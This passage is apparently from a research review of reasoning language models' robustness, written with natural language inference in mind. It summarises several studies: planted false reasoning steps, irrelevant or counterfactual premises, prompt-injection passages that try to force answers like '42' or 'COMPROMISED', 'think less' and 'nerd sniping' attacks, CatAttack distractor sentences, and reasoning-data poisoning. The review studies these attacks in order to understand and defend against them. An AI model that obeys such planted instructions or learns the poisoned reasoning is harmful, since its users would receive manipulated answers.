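| Ministral 8B | 98% | 69% |
| Mistral Large (675 billion parameters) | 97% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Among the three Mistral models, the loss shrinks from 58 points to 29 to 8 as size increases. Aravindan and Kejriwal also fitted a trend to all 13 models, but they had to guess the sizes of the commercial ones, so the Mistral comparison is more reliable.

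The models did much better when the false equation appeared as the problem author's opinion, alongside the correct equation. Average accuracy then fell by only 3 points, though Llama 3.1 8B lost 17. A planted statement can cause an error even if the model doesn't adopt it. For example, after reading that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B reinterpreted the whole problem and answered 60 instead of 45.

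An attacker usually can't write directly into an NLI model's chain of thought and has to get the model to generate the false step itself. These results show only what happens after the attacker has succeeded in doing so.

### Deduction with noise and false premises

Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used a task much closer to NLI, in which a model reads a short context and decides whether a statement about it is true or false. They tested seven models in three ways: answering directly, reasoning step by step, and translating the text into logical formulas for a theorem prover, a program that works out whether a conclusion follows.

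They changed the context in two ways:

- **Noise** adds irrelevant sentences at the start and leaves the answer unchanged. The sentences are facts from Wikipedia, logical statements such as "All dresses are clothes", or truisms such as "True is not false".
- **Counterfactual changes** negate part of the context, which reverses the answer. For example, a context may now state that all men are immortal, and the model has to reason from that.

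When irrelevant sentences were added to the context, average accuracy stayed between 73% and 74%, whether or not the models reasoned step by step. This was a gentle test, because Hoppe and colleagues picked the sentences at random and warned the models that the context might contain irrelevant details. Two of the three solved examples in the prompt also contained such details.

Translation into logic worked about as well as the other methods on the original problems but lost 4 to 11 points under noise. Irrelevant text can't impair the theorem prover itself, but the language model has to write the formulas, and one syntax error can make the whole translation unreadable, in which case Hoppe and colleagues substituted a random guess. The models mostly left out the Wikipedia facts but tried to translate the logical statements and truisms, sometimes using symbols for "true" and "false" that the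 notation didn't have. The three weakest models produced readable translations for only 4% to 37% of the problems.

When the translation was readable, accuracy was usually higher than with the other two methods. Showing the models their syntax errors made these errors less common but didn't consistently improve accuracy, probably because many of the corrected formulas still had the wrong meaning.

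Counterfactual changes lowered the scores of all three methods by about 12 to 13 points on average. Hoppe and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't override their prior knowledge or had memorised the answers. McKenna and colleagues found a similar weakness in NLI, where models accepted hypotheses they already treated as true.

However, some of the drop may simply reflect a bias toward answering "false". In the original set, 340 of the 520 correct answers are "false", so a model that always answered "false" would score 65%. On the counterfactual set, which is evenly balanced, the same model would score 50%. A weaker bias would also lower accuracy, even if the model reasoned equally well on both sets.

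Reasoning in steps before answering helped most when the context contained both noise and a counterfactual change. When the noise consisted of logical statements, average accuracy was 56% for direct answers and 62% for answers with reasoning steps.

### Spending more computation on the answer

Reasoning models are trained to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much the models reason. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning protects two OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, against adversarial attacks.

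Their clearest tests used arithmetic and harder maths problems, each with one correct answer. The prompt contained a marked passage that the model was told to ignore, and the attacker could write anything there. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. In one attack, the passage contained many solved examples with the attacker's preferred answers. In another, a language model wrote the passage and revised it after each failure, for up to 25 attempts.

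For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same usually happened when a model had to answer a question from a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". Zaremba and colleagues hadn't trained the models against these attacks.

They also report several exceptions:

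- **Ambiguous tasks.** More reasoning did little to stop an automated attacker from getting information related to a harmful request, partly because it was often unclear whether the answer broke any rule.
- **Very short reasoning.** A little more reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. The model needed some steps to solve the problem and multiply the answer by 7.
- **"Think less" attacks.** A prompt that discouraged reasoning made o1-mini much easier to fool, but had less effect on o1-preview.
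- **"Nerd sniping".** At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, though harder cases could also cause both the long reasoning and the errors.

If ambiguity has the same effect in NLI, extra reasoning should help least on pairs whose label people dispute. A bigger obstacle to applying these results to NLI is that the model could resist those attacks by ignoring the attacker's passage, whereas an NLI model has to read the altered text. If an attacker replaces "instrument" with "apparatus" in a hypothesis, for example, the model has to decide whether the new word changes the label.

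Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They either cut off the reasoning at a fixed length or added "Wait," to make the model continue. The prompt again told the model to ignore planted instructions. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of these instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Longer reasoning made little difference to whether models refused harmful requests.

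The result reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the reasoning and counted any forbidden content in it as a failure. By that measure, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of being forbidden, the chance that at least one appears among $L$ tokens is at least

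$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, the result is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This matters less for NLI if only the label counts, since a model can consider "neutral" while reasoning and still answer "entailment". It would matter more if a fact-checker relied on the written explanation as well as the label.

### Irrelevant sentences

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that mislead reasoning models when added to any maths problem. Their method, CatAttack, uses GPT-4o to write additions and tests them on DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to query than a reasoning model. Of the 574 altered problems that fooled V3, 114 also fooled the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Human reviewers found that only 60% of the altered problems they checked kept their original meaning, so the researchers selected three additions that didn't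 depend on the problem.

The table shows how many times more often each addition led to a wrong answer, compared with the model's ordinary error rate. The smaller model is a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on R1's outputs.

| Added text | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" | 1.0 | 1.24 |
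| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

According to the paper's abstract, the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of an error. But if the additions appear in the same order throughout the paper, its results show no increase for R1 and only a 24% increase for the smaller model. The question about 175 is also a false hint, so it isn't really irrelevant.

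Much of the threefold increase in R1's error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5%, may be due to chance, because the higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to an error. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of an error in one run, three independent runs with no addition would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. The actual rate for three such runs is probably lower, because errors tend to recur on the same difficult problems.

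Adding irrelevant sentences also made answers longer. R1's response grew to more than 1.5 times its original length in 28% of cases, and the smaller model's did in 42%. An irrelevant sentence can make a reasoning model more expensive to run even if the answer stays correct.

### A reasoning model on NLI pairs

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested recent models on NLI itself, but they removed information instead of preserving the label. Without its nouns, the guitar pair becomes "A is playing a on a crowded" and "A is playing an", which nobody could label with confidence. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that a model kept:

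$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. A high $R$ isn't necessarily good, because a model can keep its accuracy by relying on clues in the remaining words.

| Model | MNLI, clean | MNLI, $R$ without nouns | ANLI, clean | ANLI, $R$ without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
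| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

The two OLMo models learned from the same data. The larger one was 10 points more accurate on ordinary ANLI pairs, but the two kept similar shares of their accuracy without nouns. An $R$ of 68 means that the 7B model still labelled about 71% of the MNLI pairs correctly.

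Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly the same share on MNLI and ANLI. Mistral Large 3 kept only about one and a half times as much on MNLI as on ANLI, although Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every system except Grok kept at least twice as much. Grok's results cover only 400 pairs per task.

Reasoning didn't stop Grok from using shortcuts. Without nouns, its accuracy on new pairs written in MNLI's style fell about 23 points less for pairs that a classifier given only the hypothesis had labelled correctly than for the rest. Grok can't have memorised the labels, because the pairs are newer than the model.

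### Can longer reasoning replace size?

Hoppe and colleagues varied size and reasoning separately by testing two models from each of three families with and without steps. These are the accuracies on problems with both a counterfactual change and logical noise:

| Family | Smaller, direct | Smaller, with steps | Larger, direct | Larger, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B and 27B) | 50% | 60% | 54% | 62% |
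| Mistral (7B and Small) | 54% | 54% | 56% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 59% | 61% | 56% | 66% |

In two of the three families, the smaller model was more accurate when it reasoned in steps than the larger one was when it answered directly. A small gain was enough for this, because the larger models were only about 1 point more accurate on average when both answered directly. Reasoning in steps raised average accuracy by 4 points for the smaller models and 8 for the larger ones. The set has only 160 problems, so each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, and the individual differences prove little. But the averages suggest that size and steps work better together than either does alone.

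Other studies vary model size and reasoning length but don't settle how the two interact. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation at answer time improves robustness more in models that are already robust, and that model size doesn't explain the results. Training on adversarial examples could therefore make longer reasoning more useful, even for a small model.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested models trained on data containing planted errors in reasoning. Raising the token limit from 512 to 2,048 reduced the attack's success by 12%, but the flawed reasoning returned at 4,096 tokens and above. In a separate test, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were more vulnerable than those with 1.5 to 3 billion, because they learned both the useful reasoning and the planted behaviour better.

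Longer reasoning can make up for some of a smaller model's disadvantage, but it's unlikely to replace size completely. A small model can write as many steps as a large one, but it is much less likely to notice a false one, as the planted equations show. To find out how far this holds for NLI, researchers would need to attack one reasoning model at several sizes and reasoning lengths, with a new search for adversarial examples for each combination.
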